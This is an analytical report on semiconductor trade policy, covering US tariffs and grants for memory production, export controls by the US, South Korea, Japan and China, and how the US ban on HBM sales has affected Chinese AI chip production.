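Washington can use export licences to hold back a factory in China but not to bring memory production home, for which it relies on tariffs, grants and tax credits. In January 2026, at the ground-breaking for Micron's New York factory, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that memory makers could either pay a 100 per cent tariff or build in America.

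### A tariff without an American supplier

The tariff that President Trump had signed two days earlier was much milder. It put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of AI processors, such as Nvidia's H200, and exempted those going into American data centres. It did not cover memory sold as a separate chip. Trump said he might add wider chip tariffs later, with relief for companies that invested in American production. He imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department has found to threaten national security.

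South Korea had already won some protection in November 2025, when Washington said it intended to give Korean chips terms no less favourable than those for any country with at least as large a chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan.

A 100 per cent tariff on memory would fall mostly on American buyers unless they had an untaxed alternative. With the tariff, a Korean chip priced at $100 would cost the buyer $200. If an American factory sold the same chip for $120, the Korean maker would have to cut its price to $60 to compete. If no American factory had chips to spare, the buyer would bear most of the tariff. The present situation is much closer to this, because Micron makes almost none of its memory in the United States and would have to pay the tariff too. The tariff would probably raise American computer makers' costs for years before it moved much production. It would become a more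 serious threat to Samsung and SK Hynix once Micron's Idaho factories opened.

A tariff on chips imported on their own would also miss a lot of memory. HBM stacks go from Korea to Taiwan or Malaysia for packaging, and much ordinary DRAM enters the United States inside finished servers. To tax this memory, customs officers would have to apply the tariff to the memory content of whole machines.

A large memory factory started in late 2026 would probably not produce anything before about 2030, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A company deciding whether to build therefore has to guess what the next president will do about tariffs.

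### Grants, a tax credit and what the companies are building

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their cost. Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025. A company has to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, though it can finish later. If all of Solidigm's $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth $15.75 billion, which the company would have lost by starting construction even a month late.

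The grants are much smaller. Micron's is about 4 per cent of the $150 billion it plans to spend on American factories.

| Company | Maximum grant | Project | Planned investment | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | $6.4 billion | DRAM in Idaho, New York and Virginia | $200 billion, including $50 billion for research | Idaho furthest along, opening from 2027; New York broke ground in January 2026 |
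| SK Hynix | $458 million | HBM packaging in Indiana | $3.9 billion | Production planned for 2028 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Logic chips in Texas | Over $37 billion | Not a memory project |
| Solidigm | – | NAND in New York | $45 billion at first | Dropped in December 2026 |

The planned sums are a poor guide to how much memory American factories will make, or when. Micron announced the New York project in October 2022 and expected to start building in 2024, but it broke ground more than a year late. The $100 billion it promised there would pay for up to four factories over more than 20 years. It has since given priority to a second factory in Idaho. In the long term, Micron aims to make 40 per cent of its DRAM in the United States.

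SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM, but the DRAM dies will still come from Korea. Samsung's grant does not fund memory. Of the projects in the table, only Micron's in Idaho are close to adding a large amount of American DRAM.

The grants limit expansion in China for ten years. The Commerce Department capped the increase in wafers from new cleanrooms or production lines at 5 per cent for factories making advanced chips and 10 per cent for those making older chips. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its whole grant. The terms allow recipients to put newer machines into an existing line, even if each wafer then holds more data, but BIS's export licensing policy for the Korean-owned factories rules out such upgrades. Lee traces Washington's conflicting aims to 2022, when it both passed the CHIPS Act and introduced sweeping export controls.

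SK Hynix may have been subject to both restrictions at Dalian. Filling the empty cleanroom would have raised the plant's capacity by half, ten times the increase allowed for advanced chips, though the company's agreement with Commerce may already have allowed for the unfinished building. But the most SK Hynix could lose by breaking the limit was its Indiana grant, which is less than 1 per cent of its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. BIS's refusal to license the machines was a much bigger obstacle. The tax credit has a similar ten-year rule, and a company that broke it after claiming the credit for a plant the size of the one planned in New York could have to repay billions of dollars.

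### Why Seoul rarely withholds memory

Since 2025 South Korea has given large chip companies a 20 per cent tax credit on new equipment and facilities, and it has put together a support package of 33 trillion won, much of it in loans. The United States offers a larger credit, 35 per cent. Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix plan to put most of their new memory capacity in Korea, where they already have engineers, suppliers and working factories.

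The government can also restrict where the companies take their technology. A 2006 law on protecting industrial technology lets it designate "national core technologies", which include the design and manufacture of advanced DRAM and NAND and the stacking of DRAM dies. If the state helped pay for the research, a company needs the industry minister's approval to export the technology. Otherwise the company must notify the government, which can still stop the transfer on national security grounds. Similar rules cover foreign takeovers, so Seoul could probably block a repeat of Micron's 2002 bid for Hynix.

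Under South Korean law, using a core technology in a factory abroad counts as exporting it. So Samsung needed government clearance to make NAND in Xi'an, which it received in 2012. Anyone who leaks such technology abroad faces at least three years in prison, and in 2025 the maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion ($4.9 million). Rules like these matter when engineers leave Samsung for CXMT, but they don't stop Samsung from selling chips to a Chinese customer.

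To stop sales of chips, Seoul would have to use its separate controls on strategic goods. It used them in 2022 to restrict exports of semiconductors and other goods to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It was partly choosing between its own controls and American ones, because Washington exempted countries with equivalent restrictions from its foreign direct product rules for Russia. South Korea adopted such restrictions and got an exemption.

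South Korea has a lot to lose by going further. Chips made up about a fifth of its exports in 2024, and China was the largest market for them. Samsung and SK Hynix own factories in China that Beijing could disrupt. Beijing has punished South Korean companies before. In 2017, after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed many of the retailer Lotte's stores, and travel agencies in China stopped selling group tours to Korea. Withholding memory from the United States would be riskier, because the memory makers need American tools and South Korea depends on American military protection.

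The American ban on HBM sales to China gives Seoul another reason not to impose its own. A South Korean ban would keep few additional stacks out of China, and Beijing would blame Seoul more for the restrictions.

Seoul may still have the power that Farrell and Newman's theory implies. A Korean licence requirement for HBM would cover more than four-fifths of the world's supply and would not depend on anyone else's machines. But no Korean government has tried it, so other governments can only guess how much retaliation Seoul would accept. Seoul may be afraid to use the power or may have no reason to, and as Frieden points out, it is difficult to infer a government's priorities from its behaviour.

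### Beijing's action against Micron

China has used its power as a buyer. In May 2023 its internet regulator said Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not publish details of the problems. The decision came seven months after the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China, and many observers took it as retaliation.

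Micron got about a quarter of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, and it estimated that about half of that was at risk. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered. Micron would keep selling to Chinese carmakers and phone makers.

Beijing's ban on Micron was well timed because the memory market was in a deep glut in 2023. Micron had trouble replacing the lost customers, who could easily buy from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to the *Financial Times*, Washington had asked Seoul to discourage the two companies from filling the gap. A South Korean vice minister said publicly that the companies would decide for themselves. A similar ban in 2026 would have cost Micron much less and might have left Chinese data centres short of memory.

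### Do the Dalian merger conditions conflict with US policy?

China's competition regulator gained some influence over SK Hynix when it approved the company's purchase of Intel's NAND business in December 2021. It capped the prices of certain data centre drives at their average over the previous two years. It also required SK Hynix to produce more of these drives, supply Chinese customers on fair terms and help another company enter the market for them.

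The output condition seems to conflict with BIS's policy against expansion and upgrades. Evertiq reported TrendForce's early view that restrictions on tools for NAND with 128 or more layers would disrupt Solidigm's plans to move its Dalian plant to a newer process.

However, China's condition is measured in finished drives, while BIS is concerned with wafer capacity and technology. Suppose that Dalian makes 100,000 wafers a month and that 60,000 of them (an invented figure) go into data centre drives. After five years of 10 per cent annual growth, the drives would need about 97,000 wafers a month, which is still within Dalian's capacity, so SK Hynix could meet the condition by using fewer wafers for other products. It could also build drives with chips from its Korean factories, since the condition does not require the chips to come from Dalian.

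The two policies also overlapped for only about a year, because Dalian kept its validated end-user status until the end of 2025 and China's requirement to expand output ends in December 2026. They did not directly conflict in law, but satisfying both would have been difficult in practice if Dalian had no wafers left to move. Solidigm sold every drive it made in 2026, so SK Hynix may have had little room to satisfy both governments.

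The price cap may have mattered more. A cap based on 2020 and 2021 prices would have cost SK Hynix little in the 2023 glut but a great deal in the 2026 shortage.

### China's draft rule on memory design

Beijing's newest proposal would control technology that Korean companies reportedly want. China keeps a catalogue of technologies with two parts, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. Companies may not export those in the first part under any circumstances, while those in the second go through a review. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies and invited comments until 15 November. (Some reports wrongly date the draft to 2024.)

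The notice announces 23 additions in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and leaves the details to an annex. The notice itself does not mention memory, but the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), lists the design of three-dimensional flash memory among the restricted technologies. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, writes that the rule also covers DRAM.

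The most detailed account is HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026). It says a design would need a licence if it involved bonding wafers, moved data at 1.5 gigabits per second or more, or stored at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. These thresholds make more sense for NAND than for DRAM. No DRAM comes near that density, but all current DRAM for PCs and servers exceeds the speed threshold. If the tests apply to DRAM, and if meeting any one is enough, the rule would cover nearly every modern DRAM design.

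The rule would not let Beijing withhold chips. A ministry spokesperson said that it does not cover products made with the listed technologies or target any particular country, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The rule could, however, affect which generation of NAND the Korean companies make and what they pay for the right to make it.

YMTC's Xtacking method puts the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers. Samsung plans to use a similar method for its next generation of NAND, with more than 400 layers. Radar Digital's *SK Hynix and Samsung license YMTC technology, says Nikkei* (2026) cites a November report that SK Hynix had followed Samsung in licensing YMTC's bonding patents. The companies had not confirmed the terms.

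YMTC already has to register those licences if they involve a listed technology. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the 40 listed technologies, and China's Ministry of Commerce counts a licence for foreign use of intellectual property as an export. Transfers that had begun but not finished by then also need registration. Exporters have to name the recipient, the use and the expected value. This gives the ministry a good view of who depends on Chinese technology, although registration isn't permission.

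HardverFokusz.hu reports that once the rule is final, provincial authorities would have 30 working days to decide on an application and 15 more to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract, or about nine weeks in total if all goes well. Some exports of AI technology would get automatic licences. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) lists having chips made abroad and joint research using foreign resources among its examples, but not an ordinary patent licence to a competitor. The draft also exempts technology that has entered the public domain. Patents are published, so YMTC might argue that its patents qualify, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rule on licensing intellectual property.

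A refusal would hurt Samsung less than losing American tools would. Samsung has its own engineers and buys its bonding machines outside China, so it could probably still make the chips. It would lose its protection against patent lawsuits and might have to design around YMTC's patents or delay a product. Even so, the proposal marks a change for the industry, in which until now China has sought technology from Korea.

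### Japan's controls on chip materials

Japan tried to use a chokepoint against Korean chipmakers in July 2019. It began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. These included photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. Companies could previously get one licence for three years of shipments. Japan said it was worried about South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Seoul saw the controls as punishment for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

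On paper, Japan was in a very strong position. Its companies made about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist and 70 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. As with gallium, the danger was that Samsung and SK Hynix would run out of these chemicals entirely.

That didn't happen, and Samsung and SK Hynix kept their production lines going. They had stocks of the materials, and Japan approved its first shipment of photoresist within about five weeks, though approvals for hydrogen fluoride took longer. The 2019 memory glut also helped, because it left both companies with plenty of unsold chips.

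South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020, as Korean suppliers such as Soulbrain and SK Materials expanded. Buyers found it harder to replace the most advanced photoresist, and Japanese companies remained the main source, partly through a factory in Belgium. Japan's high market share therefore gave it lasting power over photoresist but not over hydrogen fluoride. The hydrogen fluoride case fits Clayton and colleagues' argument that a threat gives its target a reason to develop substitutes.

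Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, shortly after South Korea proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the victims. Tokyo could count the proposal as a concession, but it came almost four years after the controls began and under a new South Korean president, so the controls may have had little to do with it.

### How CXMT stayed off the Entity List

Japan has had more success in limiting what Washington does. When BIS added companies to the Entity List in December 2024, it left out CXMT, which AI Frontiers attributes to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. Japanese law also made it harder for Washington to leave the restrictions to Tokyo, which lacks the broad powers that the United States claims to restrict sales to specific companies. BIS again considered adding CXMT in May 2025, but the idea seems to have been shelved during trade talks with China.

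Tokyo lobbied even though Japanese toolmakers are largely exempt from BIS's rules on foreign-made equipment. One possible reason is that a DRAM factory needs tools from many companies. If CXMT couldn't buy etching machines from Lam Research, it might not need more coating machines from Tokyo Electron either. Tokyo may also have expected Washington to press it for a matching ban.

The Japanese lobbying may not have been decisive. The AI Frontiers account is a commentary in favour of stricter controls, and American toolmakers, which also sell to CXMT, had their own reasons to oppose a listing. Still, the result suggests that the US government does not command the whole supply chain. Washington can list a Chinese memory maker by itself, but it needs Japan and the Netherlands to make the listing effective, which gives them some influence over whether it lists the company.

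### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

China got an American export control suspended. Until September 2025, the Entity List did not automatically cover companies that a listed organisation owned, so a listed chipmaker could buy controlled tools through a subsidiary as long as the tools stayed there. BIS's affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, counting their stakes together. A joint venture owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would therefore need licences too. The rule would have affected YMTC's subsidiaries but not CXMT's, because CXMT was not on the list.

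Within ten days, Beijing responded with controls on rare earths, metals that toolmakers need for magnets, lasers and other parts. China mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share. Under the new rules, officials would review case by case any exports connected with memory chips of 256 layers or more, logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or the equipment for making and testing them, according to EMSNow's *China Expands Rare Earth Curbs, Subjects 14nm Logic and 256-Layer Memory*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all make NAND with that many layers or are moving to it, so the threat extended well beyond American companies.

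An accompanying notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) required permission to export the technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets from them. It also covered help with installing, repairing or upgrading production lines. While controls on the metals hurt buyers straight away, these technology controls make it harder for other countries to build an alternative supply.

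The two governments then reached a truce. BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, and China suspended the October controls. Both suspensions were for a year. China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States banned HBM sales. 商务部 (2025) suspended that ban until 27 November 2026, but the US ban on HBM sales stayed in place.

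Beijing made none of the HBM and could not have forced SK Hynix to sell any, but it used its power over a different input to change how many Chinese companies could buy American tools. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of linkage mainly as something a dominant country does to others, but here China did it to the United States. China also gained time, because listed companies could keep buying through their subsidiaries while the rule was suspended.

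BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule on hold from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The first suspension lasted a year, and BIS didn't explain why this one lasts only 62 days. BIS can let the rule return when the extension ends, so it can still use that threat in the next round of talks.

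## What the ban on HBM sales has done to Chinese AI chip production

The American ban on selling HBM to China has been in force for two years and survived the truce of November 2025. Samsung stopped selling HBM to its Chinese customers because of the ban. But BIS wanted to slow China's production of advanced AI chips, and its success depends on where Chinese chip designers have found their memory since.

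### Buying before the deadline

The US government had signalled for nine months that controls on HBM were coming, and AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. BIS then gave companies until the end of December 2024 to comply with the new rule, and Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million stacks in that last month. Making HBM takes months, so Samsung had presumably made or nearly finished those stacks before selling them.

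A large stockpile supports AI Frontiers' case for stricter controls, but the stockpile estimates are consistent with the large share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue that came from China.

In December 2024, Samsung could still sell these stacks legally, so it had no commercial reason to refuse Chinese orders. It was also struggling to get its newest HBM past Nvidia's tests, which made other customers more valuable. Samsung could help its Chinese customers prepare for the rule while fully obeying it, because BIS had set a date for the end of sales without limiting how much anyone could sell before then. It therefore had no need to resist economic statecraft, as the companies Chen and Evers write about do.

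A government can avoid this by acting without warning, as AI Frontiers recommends for future controls, but allies then have less time to agree. That matters for HBM because the US government needed two Korean companies to comply, and an objection from the South Korean government would have been awkward.

Other sales were harder to defend. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used the exemption for packaged processors to ship Samsung HBM stacks loosely attached to very simple chips. AI Frontiers has called on BIS to investigate whether the companies involved knowingly broke the rules.

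### How many processors the stacks can supply

Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor with about the same memory bandwidth as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, uses eight HBM stacks. The number of processors that a stockpile can supply is therefore

working processors = stacks ÷ 8 × share of packaged processors that work

AI Frontiers assumes that 70 per cent of packaged processors work when it estimates what China's own HBM could supply. It doesn't apply that assumption to its total of about 1.6 million processors from the stockpiles. The table shows figures with and without the assumption for each source of memory.

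| Source of HBM | Stacks | Processors if every package works | Processors if 70% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before December 2024 | 6 million | 750,000 | 525,000 |
| Bought in December 2024 | 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 |
| Both stockpiles | 13 million | 1,625,000 | 1,137,500 |
| Forecast Chinese output, 2026 | 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 |

If 70 per cent of packages work, the stockpiles supply enough HBM for about 1.1 million processors, and the failed packages waste 3.9 million stacks unless Huawei can recover them. The month's notice that BIS gave let China obtain about as much HBM as it is forecast to produce in a year.

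In the last row, AI Frontiers forecasts that Chinese companies will make about 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 processors, but those figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 109,000 processors, of which about 77,000 would work.

Even when counted in stacks, the forecast now looks much too high. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. China's AI chip designers have probably relied for most of the year on HBM they bought in 2024 and whatever they could get since.

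The table gives upper limits on production. Huawei also needs processor dies, and it may not have had enough of them to use all its memory. Some of the 13 million stacks may also not suit its newer designs.

### Signs of scarcity

By September 2026, Chinese AI processors were getting much more expensive. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives the following prices, citing people familiar with the negotiations.

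| Processor | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan | Over 22% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan | Over 33% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, not yet on sale | Not given, July quote | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given, July quote | Not given | 20–30% |

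Two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar price increases. Cambricon did not explicitly deny the report. When a Chinese newspaper asked about it, the company said it had not published any news of price rises and told investors not to trust rumours, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

Memory is scarce everywhere, so prices like these could rise without any ban. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence of the ban's effect, because the shortage raises both. Reuters' sources say that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) cites one Shenzhen broker's quote of about $4,000, presumably for a single stack. TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 implies $860 to $1,580 for a 36-gigabyte stack, so the broker was asking roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as much, possibly for an older product.

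At $4,000 each, the eight stacks in an Ascend 910C would cost $32,000, about twice the price of the whole board. Huawei can't be making many 910Cs with memory at that price, so it is probably still using its stockpile. The 7 million stacks from December 2024 were worth over $1 billion, or perhaps $150 each.

The size of the price rises points the same way. If HBM is half of a processor's production cost, tripling the price of HBM doubles that cost. Increases of 20 to 50 per cent therefore suggest that designers buy only part of their memory on the grey market, or that they are accepting thinner margins. (Some of the increases are measured from July 2026, when prices may already have included expensive memory.)

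Stan also reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, which it would have no reason to do if it had plenty of memory. Iluvatar CoreX diverted processors it had meant to use itself to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose order had doubled to 100,000 for the year.

The chip shortage seems to have limited Cambricon's growth without stopping it. The company's third-quarter sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa, but Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* reports that they still grew 104 per cent from a year earlier to a record 3.53 billion yuan.

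*明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可杨, 2026) reports that Cambricon's inventory more than doubled in nine months, from 4.94 billion yuan to 11.67 billion. Over the same period the company wrote down 502 million yuan, mainly because raw materials it had stockpiled for strategic reasons were getting old. It did not disclose how much of the inventory was HBM. Cambricon may have held many other parts and still been short of memory, but these accounts are also what one would expect if it had bought HBM early and was working through its stock.

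### CXMT's progress with HBM3E

CXMT, which entered the DRAM business with money from the city of Hefei and technology from Qimonda, is the most likely Chinese replacement for Samsung. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016, and was skipping a generation to develop HBM3. Six months later, CXMT was trying to make HBM3E.

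| Date | CXMT's reported progress |
|---|---|
| As early as 2024 | Begins developing HBM3E |
| February 2026 | Makes second-generation HBM |
| August 2026 | Makes HBM3E in small trial quantities |
| October 2026 | Has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers; 20–30% of chips usable |
| By the end of 2026 | Plans to begin limited production |
| 2027 | First commercial processors with its HBM3E, if testing goes well |

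The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the trial production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* adds that Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, were testing the stacks. "Risk production" means that a maker starts processing wafers before it knows the product will pass.

CXMT's HBM production has had poor results so far. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports a yield of 20 to 30 per cent at CXMT and about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. An HBM3 stack running at the standard speed transfers about 0.8 terabytes per second, while the fastest HBM3E reaches 1.2.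 A processor designer can make up for slower stacks by using more of them, but that makes a shortage of stacks worse.

CXMT has also sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield. It expects its HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign stacks, according to Reuters' source. By then, Samsung and SK Hynix were selling HBM4.

CXMT could make many HBM stacks even at a low yield, because it has the capacity to process a lot of wafers. A standard wafer holds roughly 560 dies of 110 square millimetres, the size assumed earlier for a Korean stack, enough for 70 eight-layer stacks. If a quarter of the stacks work, each wafer gives 17.5 usable ones, and CXMT would need about 33,000 wafers a month to make 7 million stacks a year. That is less than a tenth of the capacity Wang and colleagues expect it to have at the end of 2026. At SK Hynix's yield, it would need about 12,000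 wafers a month.

A more likely obstacle is the equipment for making and joining the vertical connections, which CXMT has to import, like most of its other machines. It has stockpiled immersion lithography machines from ASML, and staying off the Entity List has made other foreign tools easier to buy. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, but after that it will find it harder to expand and to move to newer generations.

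CXMT may be able to make a useful amount of older types of HBM fairly soon and then get stuck. How far it gets will depend a lot on spare parts and servicing. AI Frontiers recommends that Washington press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing any of its machines in China, which would threaten both CXMT's existing production lines and those it hopes to build.

### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, uses the faster HiZQ 2.0. 观察者网 reports that the 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Four 12-layer stacks of ordinary HBM3E would provide about the same, so HiZQ 2.0 is respectable memory if Huawei can get enough of it.

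Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes its HBM. In February, AI Frontiers suggested that the maker might be CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. Downing wrote in November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM "without a named source", when no known Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Huawei could have designed the stack without making the dies, so memory with its name on it could contain dies from almost any maker, including dies made abroad before the ban.

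*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats claims that Huawei is building and running DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen. The factories are reportedly part of a network of at least 11 chip plants behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies this, and the evidence is weak because it comes from media reports and posts by chip analysts. Huawei does have a motive to make its own DRAM, since it has to ask clients to supply their own memory.

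Huawei's next HBM design is better documented. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that its data connections will be twice as dense as those in the Korean companies' current products. Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that Huawei will present the design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Each stack has 4,096 connections, compared with 2,048 for HBM4.

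Using more connections is a sensible choice for a company that can't get the best manufacturing, because each circuit can run more slowly. Huawei could match the HBM4 standard's bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second by running 4,096 connections at 4 gigabits per second each, while HBM4 uses 2,048 connections at 8 gigabits per second.

The difficulty is that Huawei joins the layers by bonding five whole wafers together, including any bad dies. If 80 per cent of the dies on each wafer are good and the bonding is perfect, only about a third of the stacks (0.8⁵) contain no bad die. If 95 per cent are good, the share rises to 77 per cent. Even if a conference paper shows that a design works, it doesn't show that anyone can make millions of the stacks.

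### HBM inside licensed processors

Chinese companies can also get HBM by buying finished American processors. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case. The H200 contains six HBM3E stacks and the MI325X eight.

According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), an applicant has to show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The condition on capacity is awkward during a memory shortage, because a memory maker could have used the same production lines to supply an American buyer.

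In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The requests covered 3.4 million processors, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

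EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records, which date from 11 May 2026, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported on 14 July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that shipments of the H200 had begun but were "very few". Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping them, despite having some licences.

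| Stage | Processors | HBM stacks inside, at six to eight each |
|---|---|---|
| Companies requested | 3.4 million | 20–27 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | 5.3–7.0 million |
| Companies delivered by mid-July 2026 | "Very few" H200s | Unknown, but small |

If the companies had delivered every approved processor, China would have received about half as many HBM stacks as it had stockpiled in 2024, and they would have been of a newer generation than most Chinese processors use. BIS would have restored a large part of the supply its ban withheld, but to different companies. The approved buyers are mainly internet companies. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia processors each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD processors each for DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei and Cambricon gain nothing from these stacks because the stacks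 are already built into competitors' processors.

AI Frontiers explains that the decision to allow H200 sales to China was meant partly to hurt Huawei, on the theory that Chinese companies with access to American processors won't want worse Chinese ones. The ban on HBM stacks sold separately helps this strategy by keeping Chinese processors worse. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports the administration's other argument for the sales, that the chips on offer are generations behind the newest.

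Critics reply that the sales would still help China's AI industry and its military. Lawmakers and expert witnesses all warned of this at a House hearing in January, according to Nextgov. The committee's records gave them further evidence, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr.

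The administration's theory holds only if buyers take H200s instead of Huawei processors, rather than buying both. Computing power is so scarce in China that ByteDance would probably take every H200 it could get and still keep its orders with Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. Too few H200s have arrived to tell from sales whether buyers would do this. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese processors may have helped keep deliveries down, in which case Washington's permission mattered less than it seemed to.

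### Does the ban speed up its own replacement?

Supporters of the ban think it delays China's AI chip production. Chinese designers pay several times the normal price for memory or go without, and the leading Chinese maker is struggling with a product that its competitors are already replacing. Critics think the ban is creating a Chinese rival that will end the chokepoint. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, argues that tighter American controls are accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency. It cites CXMT's third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 613 per cent from a year earlier.

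That revenue is weak evidence for Zhang's argument. CXMT earned it almost entirely from ordinary DRAM, which the HBM ban doesn't cover, at prices that a worldwide shortage had raised. The date CXMT began developing HBM3E doesn't help much either. If it started in early 2024, the ban can't have been the reason, but by that spring people in the industry knew a ban was likely.

The critics have a better argument when they say that the ban gives CXMT a reason to make HBM. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17,000 per wafer of capacity. At 17.5 usable stacks per wafer, HBM3E would have to sell for about $970 a stack to bring in as much, before counting the cost of stacking. TrendForce's HBM4 prices for 2027 would put a 24-gigabyte stack at about $580 to $1,060, and CXMT's slower product would presumably sell for less. In an open market, then, CXMT would do better to keep making ordinary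 DRAM. At a price near the $4,000 a stack that the Shenzhen broker was asking, a wafer of HBM would bring in about four times as much as a wafer of DRAM, even with the poor yield.

This rough calculation suggests that the ban is helping CXMT learn to make HBM. Customers who would normally reject CXMT's stacks are testing them because they can't buy Samsung's. Japan's export controls helped Korean makers of hydrogen fluoride in much the same way.

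The ban on HBM sales raises demand for Chinese HBM, but that doesn't necessarily make it a mistake, because the controls on chipmaking tools limit how much HBM CXMT can supply and how good it gets. If the tool controls hold, CXMT could still run into trouble in 2027, however strong its incentive to expand. If CXMT gets the tools anyway, the ban gives a growing competitor a protected market. The case for the ban therefore depends mostly on how well the tool controls work.

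A ban might be worth having even if it creates a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a ban China would buy 10 million stacks a year and CXMT would catch up in 2032. With a ban, China would get 3 million a year and CXMT would catch up in 2029. The ban would keep 28 million stacks out of China between 2025 and 2028, but Washington would lose the chance to cut China off between 2029 and 2031. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will like that trade, while those more worried about a crisis over Taiwan in 2030 may prefer to keep China dependent.

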